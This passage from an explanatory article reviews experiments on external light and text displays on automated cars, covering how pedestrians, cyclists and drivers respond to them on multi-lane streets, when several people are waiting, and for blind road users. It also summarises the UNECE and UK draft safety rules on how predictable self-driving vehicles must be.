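| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.41 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.45 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.30 |

The light's effect on these ratings did not differ significantly between the three roles, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone. Its effect on behaviour varied more. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, while cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later and pedestrians' timing didn't change significantly. In two of the three kinds of scene, cyclists also looked at the car more when it had the light, so they may have been waiting for the light to blink. For a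 cyclist with right of way, this delay is slightly inefficient, though perhaps safe.

The ratings probably overstate how much the light would help a newcomer. According to the article's appendix, the introductory text told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, although the article says they received no explanation because the researchers wanted to see whether the light was intuitive. Before scenes without the light, participants read that the vehicles would not communicate with them through a display, which may have lowered those ratings. Every automated car they had to interact with yielded, so the study didn't test what happens when people expect a blink and don't get one.

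### Displays on a street with several lanes

A truthful message from one car can lead a pedestrian into the path of another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* with 45 people aged 20 to 28, who wore headsets that tracked their eyes. Participants had to cross two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded. Cars had either no display, a message about their state ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), and the type of display could differ between lanes.

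People waited less when cars in only one lane had displays. They waited 11.7 seconds on average without displays, 8.9 seconds when displays in the nearer lane showed state messages and 7.6 seconds when those displays showed instructions. With displays in both lanes, they waited 13.4 to 15.0 seconds, longer than with none. They then had more to read, and the messages in the two lanes always conflicted.

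Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if she both waited and looked at the non-yielding cars for less time than a minimum. They set the minimum from trials in which the yielding cars had no display. The table covers trials in which the nearer cars kept going and the cars in the far lane yielded:

| Nearer cars, not yielding | Far cars, yielding | Participants misled (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
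| No display | "Braking" | 5 (11%) |
| No display | "Walk" | 24 (53%) |
| "Driving" | "Braking" | 3 (7%) |
| "Driving" | "Walk" | 4 (9%) |
| "Stop" | "Braking" | 5 (11%) |
| "Stop" | "Walk" | 21 (47%) |

A message such as "Braking" describes only the car displaying it, so a pedestrian has a reason to check the other cars. "Walk" can seem to mean that the whole road is safe to cross, although it also applies only to the car displaying it. Nearly half of the participants were misled by "Walk" on a car in the far lane, even when the nearer cars displayed "Stop".

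Whether instructions or state messages misled more people depended on whether the far cars had displays. When the nearer cars yielded and the far ones had no display, the instruction "Walk" misled 42% and the state message "Braking" misled 16%. When the far cars had displays too, "Walk" misled only 4% and "Braking" about 30%. The researchers don't offer a convincing reason for the reversal. Participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than state messages, so a company that chose its display based on people's preferences could pick the one that produced the highest error rates.

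Pedestrians counted as "misled" looked and waited too briefly, but they did not necessarily have a near miss. The researchers also measured the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car reaching that spot. In the nearer lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with displays in one lane and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with displays in both. They class any margin under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. The display condition accounted for about 4% of the variation in the margin in the single-lane comparison and 15% in the two-lane one. Most participants were postgraduates who crossed by moving a virtual character with a hand controller, and they may have taken risks they would avoid on a street.

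### When several people are waiting

In *You'll Never Walk Alone*, Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025) placed 50 people at a virtual kerb with a second pedestrian standing 2 to 10 metres away. As in Alam and Bazilinskyy's comparison of trial orders, participants squeezed a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. An automated car either drove past at 50 km/h or braked steadily at 2.4 m/s² and stopped 3 metres short of the first person it would reach. In half the trials, a light bar on the bumper glowed while the car kept going and switched to a sweeping pattern when it braked.

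Perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 37.7 when the car drove past and 27.0 when it yielded. Switching the light on lowered the overall average from 34.2 to 30.6. Almost all of that drop came from the trials in which the car yielded, so the light must have lowered perceived risk by roughly 7 points in those trials. It also raised people's ratings of how well they understood the car from 57 to 79, including when the car wasn't yielding. People used the light to confirm what they could see the car doing, and it didn't make crossing in front of a car that kept going seem safe.

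Participants did not seem to mind whom the car was stopping for. Perceived risk averaged 25.6 when the car yielded to the other pedestrian, with the participant standing farther away, and 28.4 when it yielded to the participant. The extra distance from the car may explain the difference, although the spacing between the two people changed perceived risk by at most about 3 points.

This is reassuring about how people feel, but how they might act is still a concern. The other pedestrian in the experiment never crossed. On a street, the car could set off once she had reached the other side, just as someone 10 metres further along stepped out because he thought the light was meant for him. Joisten's segmented light reduces the problem by pointing towards the person detected, but two people standing in the same direction would still share a segment. Alam and colleagues argue that a display should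 describe the car's present state and intended manoeuvre but never assure people that crossing is safe, because the car cannot guarantee what other traffic will do.

### Blind pedestrians and cyclists behind the car

Light bands and words on a bumper don't help blind pedestrians. In an earlier study that Colley and colleagues cite, visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other kinds of message. But speech makes it harder to tell who is being addressed, because everyone within earshot hears the same sentence. Where three robotaxis are waiting, a listener may not know which one spoke or whether the others will stay put. A spoken "I have stopped" is safer in this respect than "you can cross". Clear vehicle motion helps blind pedestrians only if they can hear it, which is difficult with a quiet electric car on a noisy street.

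Brake lights show a cyclist behind the car that it is slowing, but not why. A display on the back could add the reason, which might stop the cyclist from overtaking a car that hides someone on a crossing. The light bands in the French survey, for example, could show a pedestrian symbol, and both vehicle displays were visible from behind.

A display would help less with phantom braking, because it can only show the software's assessment, which may be wrong. It also wouldn't give a cyclist behind the vehicle more room to stop, so gentler braking protects her more than an explanation does.

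None of these experiments tested a cyclist directly behind a braking car. Colley's cyclists rode alongside the cars on a separate path.

### When the car changes its plan

A car that has signalled that it will yield may still drive on if its software now predicts that the pedestrian won't cross, or if it has to respond to something else. Signalling later makes this less likely but also makes the signal less useful. Some of Colley's participants complained that the light came on at the last second, when they could already see that the car was stopping.

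Colley and colleagues recommend starting the signal when the car is 3 to 5 seconds away, which at 50 km/h is 42 to 69 metres. The car in Alam's experiment began braking 43 metres away, so a signal at 3 seconds would come on at almost the same moment, and a pedestrian could check the signal against the braking. With a signal at 5 seconds, she would have to rely on the signal alone for nearly two seconds before the car began to brake. The Leeds experiment with the misleading light shows why it matters that pedestrians can check the signal against the car's movement.

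The cautious solution is for the software to switch on the signal only when the car is going to stop whatever the pedestrian does next. Once the signal is on, only an emergency would justify not stopping. This would delay the car somewhat, because it would have to stop even for people who then wave it on.

An automated vehicle needs to give a separate warning before it moves off. In Alam's experiment, the sweeping pattern ended as the car departed, which was too late to warn anyone in front of it. The French light bands turned orange and counted down before the car moved. But a short countdown could end while someone who had just stepped off the kerb was still crossing, and the car would have to keep waiting for them regardless.

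### Whether clear motion is enough

Opponents of displays can point to Merat and colleagues' observation that pedestrians already manage with very few gestures from drivers. In Alam's experiment, the car's motion affected perceived risk more than the light did, and in Colley's, the light did not make pedestrians cross any sooner. A display is therefore mostly redundant when it matches the car's motion and dangerous when it doesn't. It can also fail, mislead people in another lane or mean different things on different companies' cars. Developers with money to spend on predictability should spend it on how the car brakes.

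Colley and colleagues reply that motion becomes ambiguous when a car slows down, because it may be slowing to yield, to be careful or because its software is unsure. In their driving scene, three vehicles met at a junction without signs and each had to give way to another. With all three stationary, no one could infer anything from their motion. The light got drivers moving 1.3 seconds sooner, which is a small effect (0.16), but it occurred in the kind of encounter where human drivers wave.

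Alam's results also suggest that a display can help even when a car brakes well. People understood the car better with the light, although it already braked early and steadily, much as advocates of clear motion recommend. Whether better understanding is worth the added risks depends on the street. On a quiet road with one lane in each direction and one person waiting, a light that describes the car's intention probably does more good than harm. On a road with several lanes, Ye's results are a strong argument against displays that give instructions and a weaker one against displays in general.

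In the experiments, researchers tested the same driving with and without a display, so the results show only what a display adds to a given style of driving. To settle whether a display or early braking makes a car easier to predict, researchers would have to compare a car that brakes late with a display to one that brakes early without one. They would also have to include cars that don't yield.

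Roadside equipment is another option. Respondents in the French survey ranked the poles above both vehicle displays for safety and trust. A traffic light can signal for all the vehicles on the road, which no single car can do, and it works the same way whoever made the car. But a city would have to install such equipment wherever people cross.

### What the rules require

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation on driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe and to run a safety management system. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles covered. The regulation is not yet in force, and the UK consultation, published a week before the vote,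 gave early 2027 as the expected date. The United States, where most of the robotaxis described so far operate, does not apply UN vehicle regulations of this type.

The regulation's general standard, as quoted in the consultation, is safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Such a driver is usually predictable, so the standard bears on predictability even where a manufacturer's safety case focuses on collisions. Labelling is less settled. In June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs still listed marker lamps for automated driving among the ongoing tasks of the UN's expert groups.

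In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely on public roads. The statement is still a draft. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reported that the consultation would run until 9 September 2026 and that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027.

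The draft's fifth principle is that self-driving vehicles "should behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in a way that other road users understand and communicating intentions clearly through appropriate signals. Two other principles are that vehicles should keep smooth, stable control, even during unexpected events, and should show particular consideration towards people such as pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people. The draft does not require an external display, and indicators and brake lights might count as appropriate signals.

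The government left out a separate principle on explainability, saying that other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. It also declined to set a numerical safety target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. The safety charity RoSPA argued in its response to the government that communication with other road users will need its own approval requirements.

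If Parliament approves the principles as drafted, officials will have to decide how to test whether a vehicle is predictable. Crash records won't show this, so officials could adapt Tian's judgement task from Leeds and count how many people correctly predict, partway through a vehicle's approach, what it will do next.
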